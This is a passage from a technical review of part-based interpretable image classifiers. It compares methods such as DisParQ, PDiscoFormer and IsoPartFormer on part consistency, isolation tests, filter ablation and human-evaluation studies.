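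The loss for the last step is one minus the cosine similarity between the original summary and its reproduction. Other loss terms, adapted from *PDiscoFormer*, favour coherent regions, distinct concepts and equivariance.

A linear probe, a single layer trained to classify images from a fixed description, measures how much information the reproduced summary keeps. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 83.2 percent with the reproduced summary and 83.4 percent with the original. The largest drop was 2.2 points, on Stanford Cars. Without the attributes, accuracy was 12.2 points lower, which suggests that much of what separates the categories is how the parts look, and not only which parts are present and where.

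Pardyl and colleagues tested the concepts on PartImageNet, which outlines 40 kinds of part. They first match each concept to the part it overlaps most. Normalised mutual information (NMI) and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) then measure how well the resulting regions agree with the outlines. A consistency measure, different from the consistency score for prototypes, checks whether a concept covers the same part in every image. All three are percentages.

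| Network on DINOv2 | Labels in training | Concepts | NMI | ARI | Consistency across images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PDiscoFormer* | Categories | 50 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 2.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder | None | 2,048 | 58.0 | 36.0 | 9.8 |
| *DisParQ* | None | 1,024 | 69.8 | 62.3 | 16.3 |

*DisParQ* is well ahead, partly because having more concepts makes the matching easier. With 1,024 concepts for 40 parts, one concept can match the heads of terriers and another the heads of parrots, and both count as "head". Each of the 50 parts in *PDiscoFormer* has to cover more. But the sparse autoencoder has even more concepts and does worse, so the number of concepts explains only part of the lead. Even for *DisParQ*, consistency across images is low in absolute terms.

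Results on a retrieval test were also mixed. Given one annotated part, *DisParQ* returned the same kind of part as its top match in 79.7 percent of cases, compared with at most 71.8 for *PDiscoFormer*. But *PDiscoFormer* scored higher on mean average precision, which depends on finding all the examples of the part, at 45.9 against 30.5. This would be expected if *DisParQ* splits a part into several narrower concepts. Participants in a study also rated *DisParQ*'s concepts the most consistent.

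*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) keeps even the predictions of a trained classifier unchanged. As Carretero and colleagues describe it, the method splits the classifier's final layer into part prototypes by factorising its weights. Like other analyses of a finished network, it cannot make the underlying features cleaner.

### Information from the rest of the object

A part map shows where the network takes its features from, but the information in those features may come from elsewhere in the image. A transformer relates every patch to every other, so its features at a bird's beak may also describe the legs.

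Aniraj and colleagues measure this by predicting the attributes of one part from the features of another. For each annotated part, they take the accuracy obtained from the right regions and subtract the average accuracy obtained from the wrong ones. A small difference doesn't prove that information moved between parts inside the network, because birds with black beaks may also tend to have black legs. They therefore repeat the test after masking everything but one part in the original image, which rules out such transfer. With ordinary features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the wrong part predicted attributes almost as well as the right one. Early masking reduced this effect.

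Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) used the same idea to test whole classifiers in *Keeping Parts Honest*. They passed the patches of each explained region through the transformer on their own and classified the image from the results. The table gives accuracy on CUB. "Retrained" means they then retrained the last layers with the regions isolated in this way.

| Network | Normal | Isolated | Retrained |
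|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet on a small transformer | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| *PDiscoFormer* | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues' prototypes | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 |

The drop in the third column reflects unfamiliar input as well as borrowed information, because a transformer trained on whole images has never had to process a beak alone. Retraining removes some of that problem, and PDiscoFormer then recovers most of its accuracy, while ProtoPNet stays 29 points below its normal level. Isolation is also harder when the regions are small. ProtoViT, another prototype network, fell to 0.7 percent but reached 44.8 percent when it used Tomczyk and colleagues' larger parts as its regions.

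They also tested the evidence a network assigns to each part by changing pixels. In the first test, they replaced everything except the part with a plain colour and measured how much the evidence changed. In the second, they replaced only the part and measured how much evidence remained. For *PDiscoFormer*, 43 percent of the evidence changed in the first test and 66 percent remained in the second. If a network assigns evidence of 10 to a wing and still assigns 6.6 after the wing is replaced, most of the explanation is wrong for that image.

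#### Isolating parts by design

Tomczyk and colleagues' own network, IsoPartFormer, isolates every part from the start. It discovers six parts without part labels or bounding boxes by grouping DINOv2 features, and divides each into finer parts to improve the grouping. The transformer then processes each part's patches separately. Fifteen more channels each combine two parts, and their evidence is credited to the pair in the explanation. A category's score is the exact sum of the evidence from the parts and pairs, so no hidden contribution can enter later.

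On CUB, adding the finer parts improved part quality, raising NMI from 60.0 to 68.6 and ARI from 31.5 to 51.0, while classification accuracy stayed at 89.2 percent.

The consistency and stability scores on CUB come from two groups of experiments:

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 | Carretero and colleagues |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 | Carretero and colleagues |
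| ProtoPNet on a small transformer | 2.5 | 54.6 | Tomczyk and colleagues |
| *PDiscoFormer* | 49.2 | 70.9 | Tomczyk and colleagues |
| Zhu and colleagues' prototypes | 63.0 | 79.3 | Tomczyk and colleagues |
| IsoPartFormer | 67.8 | 93.4 | Tomczyk and colleagues |

ProtoPNet's consistency differs so much between the two groups that OPAL's scores cannot be ranked against those of the transformer networks.

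### Accuracy against the unconstrained network

The next table compares the accuracy, in percent, of networks with and without a part constraint. The last column gives the main difference between the two networks besides the constraint.

| Network and data | Without | With | Difference | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, CUB | 84.2 | 79.2 | −5.0 | Backbone and training |
| *PDiscoFormer*, CUB | 90.4 | 86.8 | −3.6 | Training of the backbone |
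| OPAL, CUB | 84.2 | 85.6 | +1.4 | Fixed anchors |
| OPAL, ImageNet | 76.7 | 76.1 | −0.6 | Fixed anchors |
| OPAL, CUB, anchors in both | 85.0 | 85.6 | +0.6 | Nothing |
| *DisParQ*, ImageNet | 83.4 | 83.2 | −0.2 | Added layers |
| *DisParQ*, CUB | 90.4 | 89.4 | −1.0 | Added layers |
| *DisParQ*, Cars | 93.2 | 91.0 | −2.2 | Added layers |
| IsoPartFormer, CUB | 92.2 | 90.7 | −1.5 | Nothing |
| IsoPartFormer, Aircraft | 93.5 | 90.3 | −3.2 | Nothing |

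The comparisons in the first two rows are not like for like. Carretero and colleagues took ProtoPNet's figure from an earlier publication and compared it with a ConvNeXt-Tiny. *PDiscoFormer* adapts its backbone using category labels, but the network it is compared with is a frozen DINOv2. *PDiscoFormer*'s accuracy on CUB also varies, from 86.8 percent in Pardyl and colleagues' tests to 88.8 percent in Tomczyk and colleagues'.

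The *DisParQ* rows compare results from the same frozen backbone and the same kind of probe, so they fairly measure the accuracy lost to the bottleneck. The IsoPartFormer rows, which are for the version with a mid-sized transformer, compare isolation with full attention in an otherwise identical network. Both networks use parts, so this comparison measures only the effect of isolation on accuracy. There is no published figure for the same backbone fine-tuned in the same way without parts.

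*DisParQ*'s small losses nearly eliminate the drop in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues found with single animals. But its bottleneck learns to reproduce the summary of a network that mixes information freely, and its input features are already mixed. An attribute for "wheel" could encode that the wheel belongs to a bus, because the features at the wheel contain information about the rest of the bus. The discrete codes limit how much of this information can pass through but don't block it entirely. Pardyl and colleagues acknowledge that even coherent concepts may encode spurious correlations.

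IsoPartFormer shows roughly how much accuracy is lost by preventing the mixing. With a larger frozen transformer on CUB, isolating the parts lowered accuracy from 89.9 to 89.2 percent. Fine-tuning the last layers raised it to 91.9 percent under isolation and 92.6 percent with full attention. Fine-tuning with full attention also raised the share of a part's evidence that depended on other parts from 8 to 20 percent. Training on category labels alone therefore increased the mixing, as it does in an ordinary convolutional network, and the mixing added about 0.7 points of accuracy.

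On this evidence, using a frozen foundation model hides most of the accuracy loss because the mixed features stay in the backbone, and removing them lowers accuracy by roughly one to three points in a network designed to work without them. Nobody has yet run the isolation test on *DisParQ*. The test would also suit the interpretable CNN, whose compact peaks also summarise large regions of the photograph. It would replace everything outside the mask with a plain colour and measure how much of the filter's response remains.

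## Tests of part filters as explanations

A filter can match the head in every photograph of a cat and still have no effect on the network's decision, because later layers may give its responses a weight of zero. Overlap scores and location instability cannot detect this, since they only compare feature maps with annotated parts. So researchers have also measured how much filters affect the class score, and asked people what a filter represents or whether an explanation helps them.

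In the single-filter test on birds, average accuracy rose from 72.1 percent in the ordinary VGG-16 to 82.4 percent in the interpretable one. The test is only a first step, because Zhang and colleagues bypassed the fully connected layers, so it doesn't show whether the network uses a given filter. The network might not need a filter that detects birds well if thirty others duplicate it, and it might rely on a weak detector in the few cases where the bird's head is hidden.

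### Contributions of filters to a class score

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, trace the score of an interpretable CNN back to its part filters. For any one photograph, the layers after the top convolutional layer amount to a weighted sum, because each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. The class score before softmax is therefore

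$$y = \sum_{d}\sum_{i,j} g_{ijd}\, x_{ijd} + b$$

where $x_{ijd}$ is the response of filter $d$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and the weight $g_{ijd}$ is the gradient of the score with respect to that response. Each product $g_{ijd}\,x_{ijd}$ is a contribution to the score. The weights differ between photographs, because different photographs switch different ReLUs on and off.

A VGG-16 has 100,352 of these products per photograph, too many for an explanation. Zhang and colleagues reduce them to one per filter by multiplying the filter's total response by its average weight over the map. They justify this by noting that each part filter has a single peak, but the average weight can be most misleading when the response is concentrated in one place. If the weight is 0.5 at the peak and 0.1 on average, a total response of 10 contributes about 5 to the score, but the approximation gives 1.

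### How the decision tree grows

The method builds one tree for each category. In the tree for cats, every training photograph of a cat starts as a separate leaf directly below the root. Each leaf holds the photograph's vector of filter weights, scaled to unit length. Each step then merges two of the nodes below the root into a new node, which keeps them as its children.

The new node needs weights that suit all its photographs. It takes the direction closest to their individual weights. For example, if one photograph has weights (1, 0) for a head filter and a leg filter, and another has (0.8, 0.6), the merged weights are (0.95, 0.32). The node then drops filters it can do without, by minimising

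$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_d \alpha_d\,\bar g_d\, x_{i,d} + b - y_i\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_d \alpha_d$$

where $N$ is the number of photographs in the node, $x_{i,d}$ is the scaled total response of filter $d$ to photograph $i$, $\bar g_d$ is the merged weight, and $\alpha_d$ is 1 if the node keeps the filter and 0 if it does not. The first term penalises errors in the score, and the second penalises every filter the node keeps.

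To choose which nodes to merge, Zhang and colleagues calculate how well the tree's scores separate the cat photographs from the other training images. They turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax over all the images and add up the log-probabilities of the cat photographs. Each merge leaves one node fewer below the root, which counts as a gain of 1, so a merge is worthwhile if it lowers this sum by less than 1. At each step they make the merge with the largest net gain per photograph, and they stop when no merge brings a gain.

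For VGG-16, this leaves an average of four or five nodes below the root. Zhang and colleagues call each node a decision mode, a typical way the network uses parts. For example, a network might recognise a standing bird mainly with head filters and a flying bird with wing filters. To explain the network's decision about a new photograph, they follow the tree down from the root, at each level choosing the node whose weights are most similar to the photograph's own. They multiply that node's weights by the filters' responses to the photograph and add up the results for the filters assigned to each part.

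If two head filters contribute 3 and 1 to the score and a torso filter contributes 2, the head's share is 67 percent and the torso's is 33 percent. If the head filters contribute 3 and −3 instead, the head's share is zero, although both filters affect the score.

The part names are also approximate. Each filter in the bird network is named after the breast, forehead, nape or tail, whichever is nearest to the image region it responds to, so a filter that responds to wings gets one of those four names. Every filter gets a name, even if it responds to several parts.

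### How closely the tree follows the network

The next table gives the results for VGG-16 on VOC Part. The overlap compares the contributions of individual filters in the tree with those in the network, and equals 1 when they are identical. The error is the average difference between the tree's score and the network's, as a percentage of the highest score. The network classified 95.4 percent of images correctly.

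| Level of the tree | Nodes | Overlap of filter contributions | Error in the score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd (below the root) | 3.8 | 0.22 | 5.2 | 94.2 |
| 10th | 59.0 | 0.36 | 7.0 | 90.1 |
| 100th | 361.5 | 0.67 | 3.5 | 89.4 |
| Leaves | One per photograph | 1.00 | 0 | 88.2 |

With four nodes, the tree predicts the network's scores well but attributes them to a different mixture of filters than the network uses. The overlap of 0.22 is low partly because the tree leaves out filters on purpose to keep the explanation short.

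The leaves match perfectly because each holds the weights of its own photograph. Their accuracy is lower because the tree summarises how the network recognises the animal and leaves out how it rejects other images. The tree can therefore explain why the network classified a photograph as a cat, but it isn't designed to explain other classifications.

Accuracy is a poor measure of how faithful the tree is to the network. For VGG-M on the same data, the tree classified 95.7 percent of images correctly and the network 94.2 percent, so they must disagree on at least 1.5 percent of images, and there the tree cannot explain the network's answer.

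Zhang and colleagues also checked the estimated contributions by removing the responses of all filters assigned to one part of a bird and measuring how much the class score changed. The estimates from the tree's second level differed from the measured changes by 2.8 percent of the average score for the breast, 1.3 percent for the nape, 0.5 percent for the tail and 0.4 percent for the forehead. The paper does not report the measured changes, so readers cannot judge how large these errors are relative to each part's contribution. An error of 0.4 percent is negligible if the forehead accounts for a fifth of the score, but not if it accounts for half a percent. The printed formula also averages signed differences, so overestimates for some photographs can cancel underestimates for others.

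### Removing filters from ordinary networks

Removing a filter gives stronger evidence than measuring its overlap with a part, which shows only that the filter responds where the part is. If the network's accuracy on cats drops when a researcher sets the filter's map to zero, the network was using that filter to recognise cats.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether class-selective units matter more than others. They removed units one at a time from a small non-convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They then compared each unit's class selectivity index with the increase in test loss after its removal.

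Morcos and colleagues found that selective units were no more important than the rest. The rank correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where more selective filters mattered less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. They concluded that highly selective units might harm a network and that studying such units could be misleading.

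Morcos and colleagues also found that networks which generalise well depend less on single units. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture, the five most accurate on new images lost less accuracy when filters were removed than the five least accurate. This could be a problem for part constraints if they concentrate information in a few filters. However, Morcos and colleagues note that they did not measure selectivity for features, which would include object parts. A wheel filter that several categories share can represent one part perfectly and still have low class selectivity.

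#### Losses in particular categories

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They repeated the removals on an AlexNet and a ResNet-18, and also measured accuracy for each category. One filter in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall filter lowered accuracy for the waterfall category by 50 points. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a wheel filter lowered accuracy most for categories in which wheels are an important part.

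Removing any one filter lowered the scene network's overall accuracy by less than one point. But for more than half of the filters in its highest convolutional layer, removing the filter lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one category. Both sets of results can be true because a loss of 50 points in one of 365 categories lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points.

Choosing the worst of 365 categories exaggerates the effect somewhat, since some categories will lose a few images by chance. To check that the filters themselves mattered, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's responses at random, as Bau and colleagues had done, and removed one rotated direction at a time. The largest losses were smaller than with the original filters, so single filters in an ordinary network are more specialised than arbitrary combinations of filters.

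Zhou and colleagues found that training with batch normalisation spreads information about a category over more filters, so removing one filter does less damage. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks unless they stated otherwise, which may have made their selective filters look less important.

#### What removal misses

If two filters do the same job, removing either one may have no effect. Suppose a network recognises a cat whenever the responses of its head filters add up to more than 5, and its two head filters each respond with 8. If one is removed, the total is still 8, so the network still recognises the cat. A test that removes one filter at a time would show no effect for either, even though the network needs at least one of them to recognise the cat.

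Zhou and colleagues created this kind of redundancy with dropout, which switches off a random half of a layer's filters in every training step, so the network has to spread its evidence over several filters. Removing a single filter then harmed the classification of any category much less, and far fewer filters in the layer matched a human concept.

Removing several filters together reduces the problem. For each scene category, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly cut the filter whose removal lowered accuracy on that category most. Removing five filters this way lowered the category's accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen filters made almost no difference.

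Filters tied to categories seem to be less redundant. Liang and colleagues removed the filters assigned to planes from a ResNet-20 trained with their gate, and the network could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary ResNet-20 could still recognise planes after they removed the 10% of its filters that responded most to them. The comparison favours the gated network because its gates identify the filters it uses for planes. In the ordinary network, a filter with a high average response to planes may respond just as strongly to everything else.

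Part filters need this kind of test more than ordinary filters do, because a part constraint can produce many filters for the same part. Removing one of the many face filters from the interpretable cat network would probably show little, so it is better to remove all the filters for one part, as in the decision-tree experiments.

Even then, removing the filters does not show whether the network had to rely on them. Leavitt and Morcos point out that removal tests a network that has finished training, and that the network might have learned to do without those filters if they had never been available. They also note that the category that loses accuracy is not always the one the filter responds to most strongly, and that accuracy on other categories sometimes rises. Removal alone also does not show what a filter represents, since removing the waterfall filter would do the same damage if the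 filter responded to any streak of white.

### Filters named by hand

Zhang and colleagues labeled the filters of six interpretable CNNs, one CNN for each VOC Part animal, by looking at what the filters responded to. The table groups their labels, with eyes, ears, horns, noses and mouths counted as part of the head.

| Animal | Head | Torso | Other parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 19.2% | 36.5% | 44.3% |
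| Cat | 90.4% | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| Cow | 55.8% | 32.7% | 11.5% |
| Dog | 32.6% | 38.5% | 28.9% |
| Horse | 15.4% | 75.0% | 9.6% |
| Sheep | 44.2% | 52.0% | 3.8% |

This version of the table lists the shares for eyes, noses and ears under sheep because the published columns for horses and sheep add up to 100 percent only with that placement.

These numbers do not fit Zhang and colleagues' statement that the interpretable CNN usually represents heads. Head filters outnumber torso filters only for cats and cows. For horses, there are five times as many torso filters as head filters. The statement supports their argument that filters come to represent the most distinctive part of an animal, but a horse's torso is hardly more distinctive than its head.

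Zhang and colleagues' statement may be true of the filters that contribute most to the score. They make it after showing which image regions some example filters respond to and how much each part contributes to a prediction. A few head filters could account for much of the score, even if most filters respond to the torso. The hand-made labels count every filter equally, but weighting each label by its filter's contribution to the score would show which part the network relies on most.

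The labels probably cover only a sample of the filters. The percentages all fit multiples of 1/52, which suggests about 52 labelled filters per network, or a tenth of a layer with 512. The labels for each animal add up to 100 percent with no category for mixed or unrecognisable filters, so either every filter in the sample represented a clear part, or Zhang and colleagues left out the unclear ones. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, who let their annotators reject a filter, found no concept for 78 percent of the filters in an ordinary network.

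Zhang and colleagues labelled the filters in their own networks themselves and report no second set of labels to compare with theirs. They did not label an ordinary network in the same way, so the table shows how the named parts are distributed but not whether the constraint made the filters easier to name.

They then used the labels to examine images that the VGG-16 networks had mistaken for the target animal, marking the regions that filters had wrongly detected as parts. This could help someone understand a mistake, but they showed only examples and did not test whether it helped anyone.

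### Studies with other people

In the study of *DisParQ*, Pardyl and colleagues asked 120 paid online participants to judge its concepts and those of PIP-Net and CFM. CFM builds its concepts on a network trained with images and text. The concepts came from photographs of birds, cars and the objects in PartImageNet. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each concept captured the same part. They then chose which of four marked regions in a new image belonged to the concept.

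| Method | Correct region | Correct region, adjusted for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| *DisParQ* | 69% | 59% |
| PIP-Net | 60% | 47% |
| CFM | 53% | 37% |

The adjustment assumes that participants either recognised the region or picked one of the four at random. *DisParQ* also received significantly higher consistency ratings than the other two methods, but participants can rate a concept highly just because it looks tidy. The second task is more convincing because it has a correct answer, and participants have to understand something about the concept to find it in a new image.

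Even with *DisParQ*, participants chose the wrong region in almost a third of cases. The study also compares complete systems with different backbones and training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a part constraint. Isolating that effect would require participants to do the same task with filters from an interpretable CNN and from a matching ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues did not run such a study.

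In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used a similar task in a larger study, which covered 767 units in nine vision models. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. None of the newer models was more interpretable than GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014, so better classifiers do not automatically have units that are easier to understand.

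The task measures whether people can predict a unit's response, not whether the unit represents one part. If a filter responds to both heads and tails, the example images will show both, and a participant can correctly choose a new image with a tail. A filter that mixes parts can therefore score well if the mixture is easy to learn.

Neither study tested whether the concepts help people judge a network's decisions. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested this in *HIVE* with nearly 1,000 participants and four kinds of explanation, including the prototypes of ProtoPNet. The explanations made people trust predictions even when they were wrong, and people could not reliably use them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. This is a serious problem for part-based explanations, because one of their main purposes is to expose decisions made for bad reasons. If a prototype matches a bird's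 head to the head of the wrong species, the match can still look reasonable to someone who doesn't know the two species.

### Agreement between overlap, removal and human judgement

A filter's overlap scores partly predict the effect of removing it. Zhou and colleagues trained five AlexNets on scenes and measured how well each filter in the highest convolutional layer overlapped with about 1,200 visual concepts. They used three of the networks to train a simple classifier to predict from these overlaps which category's accuracy drops most when a filter is removed. On the other two networks, the classifier predicted the right category out of 365 for 38.7 percent of the filters, compared with 0.3 percent for random guessing. A filter that overlaps with beds therefore tends to be one the network uses to recognise bedrooms.

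Overlap is less useful for predicting the size of the loss. Removing filters that matched a concept well tended to cause larger losses in the worst-affected category, but the relationship was weaker than for class selectivity. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that such filters contribute to many categories. Overall accuracy, however, fell more when the removed filters matched concepts poorly. The best predictor of a filter's overall importance was the sum of the absolute values of its weights, which does not show what the filter represents. An explanation based only on a network's clearest filters may therefore leave out some of the filters that matter most to its accuracy.

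In the *DisParQ* study, *DisParQ* did best on both the automatic measures and the human test, but the other two methods ranked differently. On PartImageNet, the automatic measure of consistency across images is 16.3 for *DisParQ*, 12.4 for CFM and at most 10.2 for PIP-Net, yet participants found the right region more often with PIP-Net than with CFM. The human results combine three data sets, which may explain part of the difference. The automatic measure may also depend on different things from human recognition, since a concept that covers several kinds of part can be easy to recognise if those parts look alike.

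*DisParQ* also allows a form of removal, in which Pardyl and colleagues delete one concept from an image's description, recompute the summary from the rest and measure how much the predicted category's score drops. The four concepts with the largest effects accounted for 56 to 100 percent of the combined drops, so a short list of parts can cover most of the measured effect. However, the features behind the remaining concepts may already contain information about the deleted part, which would make its measured effect too small. The study's participants judged what the concepts look like without seeing these effects, so the study did not test whether people would understand the explanations or notice when one supports a wrong prediction.
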